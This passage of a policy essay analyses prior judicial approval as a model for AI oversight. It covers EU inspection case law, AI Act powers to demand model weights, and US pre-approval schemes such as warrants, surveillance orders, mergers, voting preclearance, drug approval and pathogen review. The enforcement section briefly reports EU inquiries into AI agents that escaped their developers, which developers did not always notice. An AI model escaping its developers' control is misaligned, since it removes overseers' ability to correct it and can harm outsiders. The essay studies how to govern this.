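The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, took a broader view in *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), holding that a company's offices can count as its home. French officials had raided 56 construction companies without a judge's approval and taken several thousand documents. The court found that the officials' powers were too wide and had too few safeguards.

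Later that year the Court of Justice revised its position in *Roquette Frères* (2002), which concerned a French judge's role in approving a Commission search. The judge may check that the search is neither arbitrary nor excessive and may ask the Commission to explain its suspicions in detail, but may not demand the Commission's evidence or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's courts can rule whether the Commission's decision is lawful. The national judge is therefore a weaker check than an American magistrate, who must find probable cause.

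*Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014) set out when court review after an inspection can replace prior approval. The Czech competition authority had inspected a bakery company without a warrant and fined it for withholding some correspondence. The Strasbourg court accepted that a full review of the facts and the law could have made up for the missing warrant, but found that the Czech courts had not properly examined why the inspection was necessary, how long it lasted or how far it went.

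In *Deutsche Bahn v. Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice held that its own system of review was thorough enough, but it annulled two of three inspections of the German railway company. Just before the first inspection, the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate complaint that its inspection decision did not cover. The inspectors found documents relevant to that complaint, and the Commission used them to justify going back. The ruling shows that review afterwards can enforce limits on a search, but also that the process is slow, since the inspections took place in 2011.

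The latest ruling, on 16 July 2026, concerned employees' emails that the Portuguese competition authority had seized while investigating companies in medical imaging, COVID-19 testing and payments. A public prosecutor had approved the searches, but no judge had. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Inspections by a competition authority* (2026), business emails are protected communications, but officials may seize them without a court's prior approval if the law strictly limits the seizure and a court can fully review it afterwards. The Court's *Monthly Case Law Digest July 2026* (2026) adds that this review must provide appropriate redress and allow the court to assess whether the evidence is admissible.

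Arthur Cox's *New CJEU guidance on dawn raid powers and seizure of business emails* (2026) interprets the judgment as confirming that competition authorities have broad powers. The judgment's exception may matter more for AI, because it requires a court or independent administrative body to review access in advance when officials want data from phones or computers used for both work and private purposes, and the data could reveal a great deal about someone's private life. In *Landeck* (2024), the Court had already required such a review for phone data in criminal investigations, as VBB's *AG Opinion in Imagens Medicas* (2025) explains.

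The same reasoning should apply to chatbot conversations, which can reveal as much about a person as the contents of a phone. Access to the infrastructure that hosts a model could easily expose these conversations. The July ruling concerned competition law, so applying it to the AI Act is an inference, but the Commission would be wise to exclude users' conversations from its access decisions unless an independent body has approved access to them.

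Later review is a weaker substitute for prior approval when the demand is for model weights, because a court can exclude unlawfully seized emails from evidence but cannot undo a leak of weights. European judges would probably still uphold a well-drafted demand for weights, because the developer can ask for it to be suspended. The case for requiring approval before weights are copied is therefore stronger as policy than under existing European law.

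### Inspections under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, which regulates very large online platforms and search engines, lets the Commission inspect their premises and demand explanations of their algorithms. If a company resists, the Commission asks the member state for help, which can include the police. If national law requires a judge to authorise that help, the Commission needs the authorisation before it can enter by force. The judge's role is as limited as in *Roquette Frères*.

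| Power | Who orders it | Does a judge approve it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model under the AI Act | Commission | No |
| Competition inspection of business premises | Commission | Only if national law requires it for forced entry |
| Competition inspection of a private home | Commission | Always |
| Inspection under the Digital Services Act | Commission | Only if national law requires it for forced entry |

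Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act do not let the Commission enter premises, so there is no forced entry for a national judge to approve. The Commission depends on the threat of a fine instead. This is less intrusive than a raid, but officials can seek a frontier model's weights with less judicial involvement than they may need to search a company's offices by force.

### Enforcement since August 2026

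The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

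Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that under other parts of the Act, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is false or misleading. Article 91 requires the developer to supply the information and makes no exception for simple requests, so ignoring one of these letters would be risky.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents, and on 6 November it sent further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and that developers did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). If she is right,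 written questions will not be enough, because companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

The Commission has not announced any access decision. In December a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside laboratories. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) supports more access but calls it only a first step, because developers still decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. Lena wants a public classification of those choices so that officials can compare them.

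The companies may argue that the Act does not cover the incidents at all. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions (Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*). A Commission official has said that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). That is a sensible policy, but it stretches the text, which makes coverage depend on whether someone has put the model on the market, not on whether the model has affected the market. The Commission has an easier case if the escaped model was already on sale in Europe.

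Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Whether it can evaluate a model that has never left the laboratory depends on the same exemption. If the courts interpret the exemption broadly, the Commission could demand the weights of a model that customers already use but not those of a more dangerous successor still in training.

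## What has prior approval achieved in other fields?

No American official has ruled on a permit to train an AI model, so evidence on how well prior approval works has to come from other fields. Search warrants and intelligence-surveillance orders restrain officials. Merger control, drug approval and the review of dangerous pathogen research restrain companies and scientists, as a training permit would. Voting preclearance restrained state and local governments, but it worked like a permit because they needed approval from federal officials or a court before changing an election rule.

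Refusals are rare in most of these schemes, and critics often take that as proof that nobody is really checking. The figures in the table come from different years.

| Scheme | What needs clearance | Who decides | Volume | Refusals or objections | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrants in Utah | A police search | The judge on call | About 33,500 applications in under three years | 7% at first, 2% in the end | Median of three minutes |
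| Foreign-intelligence surveillance | Surveillance or a search inside the United States | One of 11 federal judges | 257 proposed applications in 2025 | 1% in full, 6% in part | At least a week after the draft, as a rule |
| Mergers | A deal above about $134 million (2026) | Two federal agencies, then a court | 3,152 deals in fiscal 2022 | In-depth investigation of 1.5% | 30 days, or many months if investigated |
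| Voting changes, until 2013 | Any new election rule in a covered area | The Attorney General or a federal court | 14,000 to 20,000 changes a year | 0.16% in the decade before 2006 | 60 days |
| New drugs | Sale to the public | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | About 50 approvals a year | Half at first, a quarter in the end | 8 to 12 months |
| Enhanced pathogens, 2017 to 2025 | Federal health funding | The health department | Three projects by 2023 | At least two of the three cleared | No reliable figure |

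### Three minutes per warrant

Utah's police apply for warrants through an electronic system that records when a judge opens each application and when the judge decides it. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) used those records to study applications to 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Of the applications they ruled on, the judges approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually. They decided one in ten within a minute of opening it.

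The Utah Judiciary disputes the data and says its judges spend about 12 minutes on each warrant, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). The two figures may be closer than they seem, because the study's three minutes is a median, and a few very long reviews can pull an average far above the median. The average in the study's data was about nine minutes, even after the researchers removed 17 reviews that apparently lasted more than 60 hours. The recorded times also include any breaks a judge takes while an application is open.

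Some approvals are hard to defend by any measure. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time raid without knocking, based on a 2,700-word application that would take an ordinary reader about 11 minutes to read. Another spent 39 seconds on a warrant that authorised police to seize "a rose gold iPhone" but didn't identify its owner.

But judges were not approving everything automatically. They spent a median of almost seven minutes on the applications they refused, compared with less than three on those they approved. The researchers read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found only a few with very thin grounds. Approval rates also varied widely, even within one district, with some judges approving nearly every application and others less than 80%. Police officers said they sometimes waited to submit an application until a more lenient judge came on duty. That is another reason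 to choose the members of an AI panel at random for each case.

Judges with law degrees were much less likely to approve a warrant than those without. This may mean that expertise makes review stricter, but only about 7% of the judges lacked a law degree, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The study could not establish how many approvals were mistakes. The state keeps the text of approved applications but deletes refused ones within months, so nobody can compare the two.

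### One court with two refusal rates

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists. The Chief Justice picks its 11 judges from the ordinary federal courts, and they usually hear only from the government.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's measured rate of intervention is much higher when applications are counted from the draft stage. The Department of Justice (2026) reports that the government filed 254 final applications for surveillance or searches in 2025. The court approved all 250 that involved electronic surveillance and changed the proposed order in eight of them (3%). The department also reproduces figures from the courts' administrators, who include drafts. They recorded 257 applications, and the court intervened in 39% of them, modifying 82, refusing 15 in part and refusing three completely.

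The gap arises because the government must normally send the court a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. If the judge has doubts, the government can rewrite the application or drop it, and the department's own statistics leave out dropped drafts. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts an application as denied if the government withdraws it after learning that the court would not grant it. Even this count misses some of the court's influence, such as when the government adds facts to satisfy a judge who then signs the order unchanged. But a "modification" may be as small as an extra reporting requirement.

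In 2024, the court modified or partly refused 26% of applications of the same kinds. Either the judges became stricter in 2025 or the drafts got worse, and the figures don't show which.

Even a careful judge can reach the wrong decision if the application contains errors. The Justice Department's inspector general audited 29 applications that the court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. FBI rules require agents to keep documents supporting every factual claim, and none of the 29 files met this requirement. The department reported 209 errors to the court and considered four of them material. The inspector general found more than 200 other claims without adequate support in the files, although the FBI later found support for them elsewhere. The judges could not have found most of these problems by reading the applications more carefully, because the evidence was in the FBI's files.

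Congress tightened the procedure in 2024. The court must now have lawyers review certain applications, and every application must disclose evidence that might weaken the government's case. ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies, describes both requirements in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026).

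The court can also appoint outside advocates to argue for privacy or explain a technology. When a case raises a new or significant legal question, it must appoint one or explain why not. It made seven appointments in 2024, a year with 352 applications, so most cases still proceed without an opponent. In a January 2025 opinion released by ODNI, the court appointed an advocate in a dispute over a classified surveillance technique, then refused the FBI's application for lack of probable cause. The court also appointed advocates for its 2025 review of a much larger programme, which ODNI describes as aimed at foreigners abroad, and approved that programme. The refusal is some evidence that the appointments are more than a formality, but one case doesn't prove that advocates change results.

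Under the two-tier rule, advocates would represent the laboratory and its users when officials apply in secret for a warrant to copy model weights, because neither is present. At a hearing on a training permit, the laboratory is present, so advocates would instead argue against the run on the public's behalf.

### Mergers: silence means yes

In 1957 El Paso Natural Gas bought a rival pipeline company, and the government spent 17 years getting the two separated. Partly because of cases like this, Congress passed the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act in 1976, which requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait 30 days. The deal can then go ahead unless the agencies are worried and make a "second request" for information, which stops the companies from closing until 30 days after supplying it. To block the deal for longer, the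 agencies have to persuade a judge.

The US antitrust agencies made second requests, which are demands for more information, for only 47 of the 3,152 deals reported in fiscal 2022. Most of the deals they oppose never reach a court judgment, because the companies abandon them or agree to sell part of the business.

The best evidence that the scheme deters harmful mergers comes from a change to its reporting threshold, which Congress raised from $15 million to $50 million in 2001. Thomas Wollmann, an economist at the University of Chicago, found in *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that range rose sharply. Companies had apparently been avoiding such mergers because they would have had to report them, and counts of refusals do not include mergers avoided in this way.

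Thresholds also invite avoidance. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma found in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021) that when drug companies buy potential rivals to close down their research, the purchases cluster just below the reporting threshold. If regulators set a compute threshold at 10^26 operations, some developers will probably keep their runs just below it, at 9 × 10^25 for example.

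Officials can still challenge a merger after the waiting period expires, but this power may be of little use in practice. The Federal Trade Commission investigated Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 and let it proceed. It sued over the purchase in 2020 and lost at trial in November 2025.

### Rare objections to voting changes

Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 applied to places with a history of suppressing votes, which by 2013 meant nine states and parts of several others. They could not move a polling place or redraw a district until the Attorney General or a federal court in Washington had cleared the change. The state or county had the burden of proving that the change had no discriminatory purpose and would not leave minority voters worse off than before. If the Attorney General did not object within 60 days, the change could take effect.

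The Attorney General objected to 14.2% of proposed voting changes in the first decade of preclearance under the Voting Rights Act, and to 0.16% in the last decade before Congress renewed the Act in 2006. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), Chief Justice John Roberts cited this decline as a sign that the South had changed. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that preclearance had kept discriminatory changes from taking effect. She noted that the Justice Department had blocked over 700 changes since 1982, and that governments had altered or withdrawn more than 800 others.

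Later research gives Ginsburg some support. Desmond Ang, in *Do 40-Year-Old Facts Still Matter?* (2019), compared places that came under the Act in 1975 with similar places that did not. He estimated that federal oversight raised turnout there by four to eight percentage points in the long run, mostly through higher minority participation. Hours after the *Shelby County* ruling, Texas revived a voter-identification law that a federal court had refused to clear. The ruling's effect on turnout since 2013 is less certain. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for voting rights, found that the gap between white and Black turnout widened faster in formerly covered places, but the economist Kyle Raze found no such effect.

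Some changes never reached a reviewer. South Dakota passed more than 600 laws and regulations affecting elections in two covered counties between 1976 and 2002, but submitted fewer than ten. The objection rate is based only on submitted changes, so it can't show how many of the others would have drawn objections.

The Supreme Court struck down the Voting Rights Act's formula for choosing which places were subject to preclearance, but not preclearance itself. It did so because Congress had renewed the Act without updating the formula, which relied on data from 1972 and earlier. The Court's main concern was that the Act treated some states differently from others, an argument AI companies could not make. But the case also shows the risk of writing a trigger into law and leaving it unchanged for decades. A compute threshold left unchanged that long would be even more outdated than the voting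 formula was.

### Thalidomide and the price of caution

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for sore throats after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, as *Certified Safe* recounts. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the drug was approved.

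The drug company Merrell applied under that rule in September 1960 to sell thalidomide as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer responsible, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. By late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, so the FDA never formally refused it, although the case is famous as a refusal.

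Thalidomide affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but only 17 in the United States. If Americans had taken the drug as widely as people in West Germany, where it affected about 5,000 babies, the American number might have been about 15,000. This estimate is crude because the drug was on sale in West Germany for four years, often without a prescription.

Even the 17 cases occurred partly because a gap in the law let Merrell give more than two million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, supposedly for research, while its application was pending. The 1962 amendments gave the FDA more control over such trials. They also required companies to prove that a drug works, and ended automatic approval when the FDA did not act on an application. A law that required approval only before an AI model is sold could leave a similar gap for internal use of unreleased models.

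Today, a company may begin human trials of a drug 30 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objects, but it cannot sell the drug without explicit approval. Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA reviewed 302 applications for new drugs from 2000 to 2012. The agency approved half at the first attempt and nearly three-quarters in the end. Drugs approved on a later attempt were delayed by a median of 435 days, often because the company had to settle a basic question such as the right dose. Many of the initial refusals evidently led companies to produce better evidence instead of abandoning the drug.

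Prior approval also has drawbacks. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the 1962 drug amendments. He estimated that the amendments cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10% tax on prescription drugs would. But the decline had begun before the amendments and also occurred in other countries, so they were probably not the only cause.

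Better evidence comes from a later reform. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. Much of the harm from delay came from having too few staff, and hiring more reviewers was a cheap way to reduce it.

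Review deadlines can also cause harm. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were several times more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data, but if the finding is right, some reviewers approved drugs to meet the deadline.

### Where the drug model fits frontier AI

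Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has also examined whether the FDA's approach would suit AI (Carpenter, 2024). He defines approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on required experiments. He concludes, for four reasons, that it would fit frontier AI badly if legislators applied it simplistically.

An AI model is hard to define as a regulated product. A pill has a fixed formula, but a developer can retrain a model every month, and the model's abilities also depend on the tools people connect to it. A permit for a training run avoids part of this problem because a run has a beginning and an end.

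Nobody can put a reliable probability on the harms from high-risk AI models. Drug trials quantify uncertainty by comparing patients who take the drug with patients who don't. No trial can estimate how often an AI model would help to start a war, although a test can measure how often it breaks into a practice network.

The risks of AI may also spread further than those of drugs. A bad drug usually harms the people who take it, while an escaped agent or a copied set of weights can harm people who have never heard of the developer. The FDA can be less strict about allowing early trials than about approving a drug for sale, because early trials expose only a few dozen volunteers who have agreed to the risk. That order is unsuitable for AI training runs, which can put outsiders at risk without their agreement, so the stricter decision may have to come earlier.

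Finally, one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it, so a permit held by the first gives officials little control over the other two.

Carpenter thinks better testing and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these difficulties. That favours starting with a small scheme and revising it. *Certified Safe* is more optimistic, noting that few companies can afford frontier training and that they mostly follow the same steps. Both points support a training permit more strongly than approval of every product built on a model.

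### Three pathogen projects

The US review of enhanced pathogens is the closest match in subject, since officials had to judge experiments whose results nobody could fully predict, but it has the weakest record. From December 2017, the health department reviewed proposed experiments that could reasonably be expected to create or use a pathogen enhanced in a way that makes a pandemic more likely. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most such work, decided which proposals to refer. By 2023 the department had reviewed only three and cleared at least two, both on influenza.

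Three cases are too few to give a meaningful refusal rate. The important decisions came earlier, when the funding agency judged that almost everything it supported fell outside the definition. The agency had an interest in the research going ahead, and outsiders could not check its reasoning because the referral process was private.

One of the projects NIH did not refer was coronavirus research by EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH instead required EcoHealth to stop and report the result if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth denied. EcoHealth also submitted a yearly report almost two years late. The condition was specific, like a test score that would halt a training run, but NIH relied on the researchers to report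 when they had exceeded the limit.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", a broader category of work that makes pathogens more harmful. It ended federal funding for such research in countries of concern and suspended it in the United States until the government had a new policy. It also halted a stricter review policy that was due to take effect the next day. By July NIH had identified dozens of projects that might have to stop. The number rose from three projects in more than five years to dozens in two months mainly because the definition had changed, as had who was applying it. The White House's science office had 120 days to write the new policy but missed the September 2025 deadline. The temporary pause became open-ended because officials did not finish the rules, and the same could happen under the Sanders–Casar bill.

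### How to read a refusal rate

A refusal rate alone does not show how well a reviewer catches applications that should be refused. If the reviewer never refuses a good application, the refusal rate is the share of applications that are bad multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer catches. A rate of 2% could mean that 2% of applications are bad and the reviewer catches them all, or that 40% are bad and the reviewer catches one in 20.

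The calculation also leaves out people who never apply. Some have dropped a harmful plan because they expected a refusal, as companies did with mergers before 2001. Others have gone ahead without seeking approval, as South Dakota did. Neither group affects the refusal rate, even though deterring a harmful plan is a major success for the scheme and being bypassed is a serious failure.

Several kinds of data would help tell these cases apart. Reviewers should keep every draft and record why an applicant changed or withdrew it. They should also keep refused applications, so that another reviewer can assess a mix of approved and refused ones without knowing the original decisions. If similar applications go to different reviewers at random and one refuses ten times as many as another, at least one is making mistakes. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest having a second judge check random samples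 of a judge's decisions, which would be cheap.

The most direct test is to insert serious faults into real applications and count how many the reviewers find. If they found 12 out of 20, *c* would be about 60%, and dividing the refusal rate by that figure would give a rough estimate of *b*. Measuring deterrence is harder because it requires comparing behaviour before and after a rule changes, or on either side of a threshold.

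Ordinary statistics would take years to show how well a panel judges applications for training permits. If laboratories filed ten applications a year and one in ten deserved refusal on average, even a perfect panel would have about a 35% chance of refusing none in a given year (0.9^10). Catastrophes should also be too rare to measure the panel's performance. Testing whether the panel catches errors planted in fake applications would be far more useful, but members who know every large laboratory would quickly recognise a fake. A second panel could instead review old applications with errors added.

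### What to copy and what to leave

The pathogen scheme is the strongest argument for a trigger for approval that the applicant and its sponsors do not control, such as computation or spending. The surveillance audits support having reviewers sample the evidence behind an application instead of relying on the summary. For example, a panel could pick ten claims at random and ask to see the logs.

Approval by silence works for mergers because most are harmless and the agencies have decades of experience spotting the harmful ones. Officials would have no such experience with training runs, which is another reason to limit approval by silence to runs that closely repeat an earlier one.

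Thalidomide complicates the case for firm deadlines. If Kelsey had been allowed to restart the review period only once, she would have had to decide early in 1961, months before anyone connected the drug with birth defects. She could have refused it for lack of evidence, but her superiors were under heavy pressure from Merrell. A training permit should therefore let the panel pause the deadline when specific information is missing, even though this would make some reviews slower than under the *Freedman* timetable.

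The speed of ordinary warrants is a poor guide to how quickly a court could review requests for audit access. A Utah judge usually has to decide whether a police officer's account makes it fairly likely that a house contains drugs. A request to copy a model's weights raises harder technical questions, and the surveillance court's practice of questioning draft applications would suit it much better.

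Other advantages are harder to reproduce for AI training. Voting officials could check whether each new rule would leave minority voters worse off than the old one, but laboratories train new models because they will differ from the old ones. Drug reviewers can compare treated patients with a control group, which is harder to arrange for a training run. Pathogen officials could withhold public money, which gave them power over university scientists but would matter little to a company that raises billions from investors. A training permit would therefore need penalties that apply whoever funds the run.
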